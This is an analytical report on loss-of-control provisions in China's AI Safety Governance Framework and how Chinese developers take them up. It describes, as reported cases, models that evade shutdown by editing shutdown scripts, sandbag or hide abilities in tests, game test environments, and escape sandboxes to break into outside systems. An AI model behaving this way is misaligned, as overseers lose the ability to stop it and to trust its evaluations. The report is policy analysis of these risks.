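# Loss-of-control provisions in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and their uptake by developers

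## Who writes the Framework and what legal weight it has

China's AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a guidance document on the dangers of artificial intelligence and the measures that governments, companies and users can take against them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts most of China's AI security standards, published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026. All three versions cover topics ranging from biased training data to foreign export controls on chips, including loss of control (失控, shikong), which in its broadest sense means AI that acts outside human command. In 3.0, TC260 added reports of models that had refused to shut down or had hidden their abilities during tests.

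The Framework is not legally binding, but the regulator that guides its drafting also supervises public AI services in China, so developers have some reason to read it closely.

### TC260 and the regulator behind it

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which oversees national standards. It dates from 15 April 2002, according to *全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee) (TC260)*, a database entry by the United Nations institute UNIDIR that uses the committee's older name. By about 2016 it had grown from 48 members to 81, according to a report from the time, The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules*. Most were officials or representatives of Chinese technology companies, though some foreign companies had joined. Its seven working groups now cover subjects including cryptography, data security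 and emerging technology.

In practice the committee answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and public AI services. The CAC is also a Party body. CSIS, a Washington research centre, explains that its name is the public label of an office of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, was among the opening speakers at TC260's plenary on 31 March 2026, according to the agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe TC260 simply as an organisation under the CAC, without mentioning its formal position. Their description is more useful for judging the Framework, since the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*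 (2026) credits the CAC with guiding the work.

### Who holds the pen, and why September

The Framework's lead drafter changed between versions 2.0 and 3.0. CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, led the drafting of 2.0, organising AI institutions, research institutes and companies under CAC guidance, according to the CAC's announcement, which the newsletter Geopolitechs carried in English in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The official notice for 3.0, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre first. CNCERT-CC is absent from that notice, though it may still have contributed. All three bodies are linked to the CAC, so the change could be just an internal reassignment.

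Outsiders also take part. Sheehan and Singer found leading laboratories and universities in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, along with companies including Alibaba and Huawei. So at least one of the developers the Framework is meant to influence contributed to the text.

*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's 央广网, quotes the lead drafters of 3.0. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre named gaps in routine testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Academy described layered checks in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review and spot-check. Neither man's quoted remarks mention AI escaping human control. A short, edited news item is weak evidence of the drafters' priorities, but the omission is consistent with a document in which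 loss of control is one of dozens of concerns.

The September release date follows the CAC's calendar for Cybersecurity Week, an annual public campaign. Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) said beforehand that the 2025 edition in Kunming would include an opening ceremony, a technology forum, a trade expo and twelve sub-forums. TC260 held standards meetings in Kunming that week, with more than 900 Chinese participants by SESEC's count, so many of the people who would turn the Framework into standards were already there. In 2026 the release came at the Week's opening ceremony in Jinan.

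Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework's main audience is domestic, though there is a case that it is meant for show abroad. TC260 issues an official English translation alongside the Chinese, and it presented version 1.0 as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. Sheehan and Singer point out that Beijing could have launched 2.0 at the United Nations General Assembly a week later but used that stage for a different initiative. They also emphasise that domestic standards followed 1.0 within months. The second argument is stronger because a standards programme takes more work than choosing a launch venue.

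### Where the Framework ranks

Chinese instruments differ greatly in force. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Instrument | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 | Binding, with penalties |
| Departmental rule | Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other departments issued in 2023 | Binding on the services in its scope |
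| Mandatory national standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-generated content | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | GB/T 35273, on the security of personal information | Voluntary, unless a regulator makes it a condition of approval |
| TC260 practice guide | Draft general guide to the safe application of AI, January 2026 | Advice |
| Framework document | AI Safety Governance Framework | Advice at the most general level |

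The dividing line in the table comes from Article 2 of the Standardization Law (全国人大常委会, *中华人民共和国标准化法*, 2017), which requires companies to follow mandatory standards but only "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones. According to China Justice Observer's summary of the law, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard.

Recommended standards are not binding, but they can influence how companies comply with the law and how regulators enforce it. The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* treats them as a good reference point for companies working out how to meet a law. In June 2026, the lawyers Li and Zhou wrote in *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection* that they expected the draft revision of GB/T 35273 to shape enforcement even though it is nonbinding. This is because a statute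 may require "necessary measures", and an inspector who has to decide what is necessary will turn to the official list closest at hand.

Practice guides rank one step lower. TC260's secretariat issues them, and its foreword to the January 2026 draft, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), describes the series as technical documents related to standards, meant to publicise standards and give practical guidance. The listed drafting organisations include Alibaba's cloud company and ByteDance's Volcano Engine.

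The Framework ranks lower still, because it is none of the five kinds of standard listed in Article 2 of the Standardization Law (national, industry, local, association and enterprise). The CAC called 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260. The contents page of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists a chapter on legal liability, while that of Framework 3.0 lists no equivalent. Sheehan and Singer state that 2.0 is not a binding regulatory document. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television the same about 3.0, in an interview that appeared in English as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

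However, Wen also called 3.0 a benchmark and said regulators may follow it when they manage the risks of AI products. In September 2025, Geopolitechs went further, treating the yearly update as the CAC's substitute for new binding law. It argued that the agency slowed down on binding legislation after its generative AI rules and kept its influence through TC260. But the CAC's soft documents are not the only channel for regulating AI. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reported that the legislature voted in October 2025 to amend the law, adding an article on AI in force from 1 January 2026.

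Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Both are voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260's work on standards gives this some support. It published a draft map of the standards needed to carry out 1.0 four months after its release, and ten days after 2.0 came out it called for organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Neither step created a duty for anyone, and both concerned the Framework as a whole rather than loss of control.

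### How the text is built

All three versions of TC260's Framework cover the same topics in the same order. They open with principles, classify risks, propose technical countermeasures, set out governance measures for the state and society, and end with safety guidelines for particular people or stages of work.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) links the risks it lists to countermeasures. For example, its risks of application include the chance that AI will help non-experts design or obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Under the countermeasures, developers should exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training and improve their ability to trace the end use of their systems. The document uses "should" throughout and introduces its closing guidelines with "We propose", which is the wording of a recommendation rather than an order.

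TC260 has kept the Framework's basic structure but changed much within it. Version 1.0 sorted risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from its use. (Geopolitechs credits 1.0 with a third class, but TC260's text has only two.) Version 2.0 added derivative risks, meaning the wider effects on jobs, resources, ethics and society. It also introduced a method for grading risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. In 1.0, TC260 wrote the guidelines for four audiences: model developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the switch to arranging them by stage of a system's life. Version 3.0 keeps this arrangement, with guidelines for research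 and development, deployment, operation and use.

Version 3.0 has three appendices, which cover risk grading, the management of AI agents, and principles for trustworthy AI. An agent here is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human input. The agent appendix takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, more than the other two appendices together. TC260 explains the emphasis in the preface, saying that over the past year AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

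### The five developers

Five Chinese companies make most of the models that matter here.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, makes general-purpose language models and published the weights of its best-known ones, V3 and R1. Weights are the trained parameters of a model; anyone who has them can run the model and modify it.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family. It has released the weights of many Qwen models and kept some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max, for paying customers of its cloud.
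- Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and has released weights for its main ones, including GLM-4.5.
- Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi assistant and released the weights of the Kimi K2 model behind it.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao assistant. It has mostly kept its leading models closed and sells access through Volcano Engine, though it has released some others openly.

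Open weights make a model harder to control. TC260 notes in version 3.0 that others may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that no one can repair every copy at once. DeepSeek, for example, cannot recall R1, whose weights are open, whereas a company that runs a closed model can change it or withdraw it from all its users within hours.

### What would count as uptake

Uptake of the Framework's provisions can mean a binding rule, a required test, or a developer's visible practice. These are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

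A provision has become a binding rule when its substance appears in a law, a departmental rule or a mandatory standard, or in a recommended standard that a regulator has made a condition of approval. The text must be in force and state the duty, so drafts and work plans do not count. The text must address the same kind of loss of control as the provision. In version 1.0, TC260 also uses "loss of control" for ordinary failures, such as a self-driving system that breaks down after misuse or attack, and a binding rule about such failures does not cover a model that resists shutdown.

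A required test is one that a developer must run or pass to offer a model. Evidence that loss-of-control tests are required would be an approval procedure, or a standard behind it, with test items that check whether a model evades shutdown, deceives its testers or takes permissions that nobody gave it. Compulsory testing in general proves little, because Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date. A model could pass a long official content test without being tested for any loss-of-control behaviour.

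Visible practice is whatever outsiders can observe, including safety sections in technical reports, published test results, delayed releases, limits on what users may do, and independent testers' results. This evidence is incomplete because a company may test in private and publish nothing. A company's silence therefore shows a lack of transparency but is only weak evidence of what it does internally.

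It is harder still to establish why a developer acted. A company that holds back a model or publishes a test for deception may be following the Framework, but it may also be copying American competitors, reassuring corporate customers or preparing for foreign regulators. Better evidence would be a company statement that cites the Framework, or a change of practice that came soon after a new version and had no commercial explanation. Even a close match between text and practice can mislead, because companies help write these documents, and a recommendation in 2.0 that Alibaba follows may have come from Alibaba itself.

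## What the Framework means by loss of control

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, also describes a skidding car or a spreading fire. In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the military lawyer Li Qiang found no established definition of the word for AI in Chinese literature and wrote his own, based partly on a passage in Framework 2.0. Readers have to infer TC260's own meaning from the Framework's clauses, which changed with each version.

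### From a future scenario to reported behaviour

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) devotes one sentence to AI escaping human control. Under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", it lists five things AI might do: acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. The sentence comes last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and upheavals in employment, fertility and education. None of the framework's four governing principles mentions loss of control.

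TC260's English text of 1.0 states without qualification that "there is a risk" of this scenario. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), reported the same clause more cautiously, writing that TC260 could not rule out such a future. The Chinese text of 2.0 is also hedged this way, which is appropriate because nobody had observed such a scenario.

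Version 2.0 added a possible trigger for loss of control. In the passage that Tsinghua CISS reproduces, TC260 wrote that AI might one day make a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence, then go through much the same steps as in 1.0 and compete with humans for control. Version 1.0 had not explained how ordinary software would come to copy itself and seek power. The leap fills that gap, but such a sudden change would leave regulators little time to react.

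TC260 also added a governing principle in version 2.0, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". Under this principle, TC260 called for basic norms for trustworthy AI, covering technical safeguards, cooperative governance and value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people want). It also called for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap" in governance logic, according to China Daily. Reuters described an expert interpretation on the same site that raised the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

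TC260 changes tense in version 3.0, writing in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build one better still. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control, and calls for attention and vigilance. Thorbecke (2026), in the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes this as a trend that AI "may show", but the Chinese phrase, 已显现出, means that the trend has already appeared.

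The bigger change is in the list of risks. Entry 2.1.1(d) of 3.0 has the title "behaviour deviates from expectations". TC260 writes there that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and get round safety protections, and it may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A text box beside the entry describes cases that, according to TC260, the industry has reported:

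- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real external systems.

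TC260 names no company or model. The last case closely matches an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TC260 also had a Chinese example available, since Reuters reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a British sandbox (a sealed test environment) in August.

Entry 2.1.1(d) of version 3.0 classifies a model's deception of its testers as a technical defect, in the same list as hallucination and weak resistance to malicious prompts, whereas version 1.0 treated uncontrollable AI as an ethical question and listed it beside unemployment. The entry also describes a different motive from the older clauses. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 included self-awareness among the steps towards a struggle for control, but the model in the 3.0 entry breaks rules to finish its task, which doesn't require self-awareness.

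TC260 also kept the older idea of escape from human control, which the introduction to the chapter on risks still gives as an extreme case of secondary (or derivative) risk. So 3.0 treats disobedient models as a present flaw in the technology, and a general escape from human control as a possible consequence for society. TC260 links the two a little in the text box, where it writes that, as models become more autonomous, such behaviour may defeat safety constraints and let models evade human intervention.

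### Weapons knowledge and autonomous cyberattack

This comparison includes the clauses on weapons and cyberattack because TC260 has described both partly in terms of control. The warning in version 1.0 about non-experts and nuclear, biological or chemical weapons also covered missiles. TC260 placed it under the misuse of dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

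In 2.0, TC260 explained that models train on data so broad that it contains basic theory about these weapons, and that retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up documents while it answers, adds to what they can supply. It warned that without effective management, extremists and terrorists could gain the knowledge and ability to make and use such weapons, and existing controls would fail. Tsinghua CISS quotes 2.0 as calling this a loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities. Version 1.0 described much the same danger but did not use the word 失控 (loss of control) for it.

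Version 1.0 assumes that a person directs a cyberattack. It lists ways an attacker might use AI, from cracking passwords and sending phishing emails to designing cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. Version 3.0 has a group of entries on cyberattacks, and people still direct the attacks in some of them. TC260 writes that attackers can now launch complex operations by typing instructions in ordinary language, and may build and spread weapons that attack autonomously. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples risk structural failure.

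Entry 2.2.3(c) covers attacks that no person directs. An agent with a legitimate goal oversteps the rules, forms an intention to attack by itself, and carries it out. TC260 says that in serious cases this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. In the accompanying box, TC260 adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken through the limits of test environments. It also says that when behavioural constraints, isolation and live monitoring are all weak, a model's faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations.

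### Four senses of one word

TC260 therefore uses 失控 (loss of control) and related terms for at least four things: AI escaping human command, an agent misbehaving at work, the spread of dangerous weapons knowledge, and the failure of one robot in a group. Each meaning fits some cases poorly.

Suppose a laboratory lets AI systems do most of its research. Staff approve every step and no system disobeys, but the work moves too fast for anyone to check it properly. This case doesn't match the scenario in 1.0 or 2.0, because no machine seeks power or competes with anyone. It does match the worry in the preface to 3.0 about technology outrunning human foresight. It also fits the definition in Li's glossary, where loss of control means that a thing stops running according to rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. Because the definition joins these two conditions with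 "or", the laboratory counts as a loss of control even though its machines do nothing wrong.

Loss of control can mean an agent misbehaving in operation. In principle 1.5 of version 3.0, TC260 singles out loss of control over agents' behaviour as a prominent risk. The CAC and other departments had already used a similar term in their May 2026 guidelines on agents. Reuters reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, which makes it sound like an engineering fault.

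The hard case is an agent that attacks a network to finish a legitimate task, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Synced's *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes how models taking a test called ExploitGym found that they had no internet access. To get the answers, they first found a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in OpenAI's internal system for supplying software packages. *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？*, by Hu Hanyan and Qin Sheng (2026) for the Shanghai news site The Paper, summarises an independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Li Zhongrui, a researcher at the security group DARKNAVY, told Hu and Qin that in some of these incidents nobody had ordered an attack, and the model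 chose to cheat to finish the task and score higher.

Synced calls that event a loss of control (失控) in its first sentence. TC260's two closest entries, on deviant behaviour and on autonomous cyberattack, describe this kind of event without using the term. A 2025 white paper on agent safety that Li quotes defines "behavioural loss of control" as an agent leaving its set path with unpredictable physical consequences, which would exclude a break-in confined to computers. The event fits Li's own definition more clearly. It is debatable whether the agents departed from human objectives, since they kept their assigned goal, but people plainly failed to oversee 1,200 agents that were meant to be working alone.

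Li also borrows two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips or funds the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. Li suggests that both tests could apply to AI by analogy, and in this case they lead to opposite conclusions. OpenAI built the agents, equipped them and set their tasks, so it had something like overall control throughout. Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI lacked effective control. The difference shows how a company can remain responsible for a system that it has failed to restrain.

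Hu and Qin caution that testers had mistakenly left internet access open in some of the cases that companies disclosed, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to models breaking out. An agent that attacks a real website because a tester accidentally connected it to one has done roughly what the tester asked, so the loss of control began with the tester. Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, offered them a better scale for such cases. It separates agents that misunderstand the task and act wrongly, agents that understand it but break through prohibitions to complete it, and agents that do things no user asked for. He called the last group the rarest and most dangerous. Only that group comes near the power-seeking AI of version 1.0.

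**Weapons knowledge spreading.** An open-weight model that accurately answers a terrorist's questions about a pathogen is fully obeying its user. The wording of 2.0 still counts this as a loss of control, but here the people who used to guard the knowledge lose control of it. Making models perfectly obedient would make this problem worse. The two dangers call for different tests, and a model could pass a thorough test for deception but fail one for weapons knowledge, or the reverse.

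In version 3.0's entries on embodied AI (AI that runs a physical body such as a robot or vehicle), loss of control means one unit failing within a group. TC260 warns that in smart warehouses, connected traffic, drone swarms and production lines, one unit's loss of control can spread and cause disorder, paralysis or a chain of accidents. The law scholar Wen Yuheng said on state television that TC260 had listed agents and embodied AI separately because agents' actions in virtual space now affect the physical world.

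TC260's phrase 单体失控 (loss of control of a single unit) covers both a warehouse robot that drives into a shelf because glare has blinded it and one whose planning software ignores the stop command because stopping would delay the delivery. The first robot needs a better sensor, while the second is a case of the shutdown problem from TC260's text box. Searching 3.0's entries on models, agents and robots for 失控 would find the blinded robot but miss the model that rewrote its own shutdown script, because TC260 uses milder words for the model. A search for these provisions in later standards should therefore cover the behaviour as well as the word.

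### How Apollo Research draws the lines

Western usage is hardly more consistent. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and governments and found that definitions of loss of control varied widely, with some including failures that already happen and others covering only superintelligent systems. Apollo Research gave up on finding one definition. Its *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead compares 12 concrete scenarios from the literature on two scales: severity, which combines the number of people affected with the degree of harm, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. It uses these scales to derive three grades.

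| Grade | Threshold | Clauses or cases that could fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event | The break-in at Hugging Face; the blinded warehouse robot |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but not impossible to contain | The large cyber incident without warning in 3.0; a paralysed transport network |
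| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, ending in human extinction | The worst outcome of the struggle for control in 1.0 and 2.0 |

The placings in the right-hand column are a reading of the clauses; Apollo did not grade the Framework. Apollo classifies events by how bad the outcome is, while TC260 mainly divides risks by their origin and grades them under a separate scheme. If the outcome of an agent's cyberattack worsened, Apollo's classification could change from Deviation to Bounded loss of control, while the attack's place in TC260's list stayed the same.

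Weapons knowledge does not fit easily into Apollo's scheme. The triggers Apollo considers are malfunctions, either misalignment (a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended) or breakdown, and a model that helps a terrorist is not malfunctioning in either way unless its makers trained it to refuse. Apollo's scale also handles the second case in TC260's text box poorly. A model that hides its abilities during a test barely counts as a Deviation because it has not yet hurt anyone, although TC260 notes that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluation. Apollo covers this problem separately as a "state of vulnerability", which a society enters when at least one advanced AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a Bounded or Strict event. Systems can bring this state about by exploiting flaws to widen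 their own access, which is close to what TC260 describes in entry 2.1.1(d).

Apollo recommends that any policy instrument that refers to loss of control specify which grade it means, since mixing grades invites overreaction to small failures and poor preparation for large ones. This advice is relevant to the Framework because a drafter turning "preventing loss of control" into a standard could write a rule about emergency stops on robots and correctly claim to have implemented the principle.

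### Xi Jinping's sentence in principle 1.5

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping gave the opening keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI's dangers, quotes extracts from the official English text. Two months after the speech, TC260 published version 3.0 of the Framework with a rewritten principle on loss of control. The left column below quotes Xi from the official English text, and the middle column paraphrases the Chinese text of principle 1.5.

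| Xi, July 2026 | Principle 1.5 of 3.0, September 2026 | In 2.0's principle? |
|---|---|---|
| "a consensus-based global governance framework" | Build international consensus on governance | No |
| "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | Systems of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | No |
| "strengthen the line of security" | Strengthen the bottom line of safety | No |
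| "prevent abuses and malicious use" | Guard against abuse and malicious use | No |
| "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Ensure that AI always remains under human control | Yes |

The phrases come in the same order as in Xi's sentence, except for the call for consensus, which comes slightly earlier in principle 1.5. (Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security, which accounts for the difference in the third row.) Since most of these phrases are absent from the 2025 principle, TC260 almost certainly took them from the speech. This is unsurprising, as TC260 works under the guidance of a Party office. Elsewhere in 3.0, TC260 adds the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched around the time of the speech, to its principle on international cooperation.

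In the last row, the order is reversed. TC260 wrote in 2025 that AI should always remain under human control, ten months before Xi said it in Shanghai. Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, which are names of risk classes in the Framework. His speechwriters may have drawn on TC260's text, or both may have drawn on older official language. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that the world must prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and keep the ability to press the stop button.

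Xi's sentence also displaced parts of the 2025 principle, which included a call for value alignment and a warning about loss-of-control risks to human survival. Neither phrase appears in principle 1.5 of 3.0, where the named danger is misbehaving agents and the remedies are law, monitoring and emergency response. TC260 still addresses human survival in principle 1.1, which now lists threats to human survival and development among the risks that call for timely action. In 1.0, it had mentioned only national security, the public interest and individual rights. TC260 also proposes research on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks and keeps its norms for trustworthy AI in an appendix.

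### What Chinese leaders mean by control

Specialists disagree about how much to infer about Xi's view of AI from his phrase. MIRI reads it as a warning that AI could escape human control, and lists it with statements by Chinese scientists who certainly mean that. One of them, Andrew Yao, a leading figure in China's AI safety institute, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI was collecting evidence that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection favors that conclusion.

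Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, is more doubtful. In the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project that collected specialists' responses to the speech, she notes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the concern at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. She thinks Xi probably meant AI systems running amok, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense used by the international AI safety community. "Controllability" (可控) has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested to her a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human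 judgement and power in an age of AI.

Arcesati does see one hint of the narrower reading in Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks, which might show concern about flaws in model design. The hint is weaker than it looks, because version 2.0 already had both classes, and a speechwriter could have copied them without any view on model design.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group reads the same phrase as a change of posture. Safety used to come near the end of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI, and this time Xi gave it a prominent place. She thinks Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and that it has become pressing now that those models are near the frontier. She also points to a less flattering motive, which is that a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to show that it shares other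 countries' fears. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

Other evidence suggests that extreme scenarios remain a minority concern in Beijing. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

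On the day TC260 released 3.0, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun sharply rebuked an essay on AI's dangers by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had also described AI development as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) interprets Beijing as wanting an equal say when countries set the standards. Beijing could reject Amodei's terms and still accept that models resist shutdown, so the rebuke is poor evidence that Beijing is insincere about the Framework.

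At the White House on 24 September, Xi again asked for AI to stay under human control (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) adds that during the visit Xi also called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The two concerns were also paired in Shanghai and in principle 1.5. This favours Arcesati's broader reading of what the leadership means, since someone who feared only misaligned AI would have little reason to mention malicious users alongside it so regularly.

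The text of 3.0 resolves part of her doubt. She wrote in July, before TC260 published its descriptions of models that disable shutdown scripts and deliberately underperform in tests. Those are clearly alignment failures, and they appear in a document that a Party-run regulator guided. In Beijing, "human control" probably covers political order, misuse and cybersecurity, and since September 2026 has explicitly covered misaligned models as well, at least for the technical officials who write the Framework. How far Xi shares their concern is unknown.

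Arcesati proposed watching whether the speech led to faster research on technical safety or to tighter regulation of the industry. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same collection, expects tighter regulation, with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers may release, even though Xi also reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI.

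## What the Framework asks developers to do

TC260 pairs the risks in its Framework with countermeasures, five of which address loss of control. It calls for human control of final decisions at critical stages, a way to halt a system in an emergency, training data free of weapons knowledge, checks for flaws passed on by open models, and incident monitoring. Geopolitechs likened version 1.0 to a "declaration" of goals and principles, and most of these measures first appeared in 2.0. TC260 adjusted its technical and governance measures again in 3.0, according to the release notice published by 新华网, so the clauses quoted below are from 2.0 unless otherwise noted.

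### Five countermeasures

TC260 put human control at the top of a new appendix to version 2.0, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI". The principle, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, calls for a human control system at critical stages of AI systems in general, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". In version 1.0, TC260 had only advised users in key sectors, such as hospitals or banks, not to rely entirely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch back quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. TC260 kept the appendix in version 3.0, where it fills two pages.

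Deciding which stages are critical is difficult. A coding agent that repairs a program reads files, writes a patch, runs tests and pushes the change to a live system. Most engineers would ask for human approval at the last step. That rule would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because their decisive step was escaping a test environment that had no internet access. Nobody had marked that step for approval because nobody expected it.

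For "extreme situations", TC260 suggested in 2.0 "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". In software, a circuit breaker halts a process automatically when a measurement passes a limit, while one-click control lets a person halt it. The idea is sound, but the examples that TC260 added in 3.0 show how it can fail. An agent with permission to edit files on the machine where it works can rewrite a shutdown script stored there. To prevent this, the stop mechanism has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as a second machine from which an operator revokes the agent's passwords and ends its processes. TC260 acknowledges the general problem in the text box of 3.0 by listing interruptibility among the things that such behaviour puts in doubt.

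One-click control also presupposes that somebody has the button. For an open-weight model, which its developer cannot recall, that is whoever runs the copy.

In version 1.0, TC260 told developers to keep sensitive data on weapons out of training. It repeated this in version 2.0 for "high-risk fields" such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Filtering training data suits open-weight models better than most safeguards do, because a user who can retrain a model may remove its refusals but would have to find the missing material himself to add the knowledge. However, as TC260 described in version 2.0, a model that looks up documents while it answers can supply what its training left out. It is also unclear which data counts as sensitive, since a good microbiology textbook contains much that a weapon-maker would need.

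TC260 first addressed flaws inherited from open models in version 2.0 of the Framework. If a bank built its customer assistant on a Qwen model, any defect in Qwen would turn up in the assistant and in every other product built on the same model. The countermeasure is a single sentence saying that assessment of how such flaws spread "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer reasonably call this unsatisfying. TC260 doesn't specify whether Alibaba should assess Qwen before release or the bank should assess what it downloaded. The countermeasure also concerns hidden defects, which are different from dangerous abilities that work as designed.

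Version 3.0 seems to go further in restricting people who download models. In a state television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that 3.0 lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models, and described these as red lines. Her guest, the law scholar Wen Yuheng, answered with a general point about balancing safety and innovation. Such prohibitions bind careless or malicious users at most, and don't address the most important decision about an open-weight model, which is whether to publish it.

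The Framework's provisions on incident monitoring have grown with each version. In 1.0, TC260 proposed sharing information on AI threats and preparing emergency responses. In September 2025, the month of version 2.0, it also issued an emergency-response guide for classifying and grading AI incidents, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In 3.0, it added monitoring, early warning and emergency response to the principle on loss of control. According to 央广网, the company's role is to be able to discover, locate and deal with a problem.

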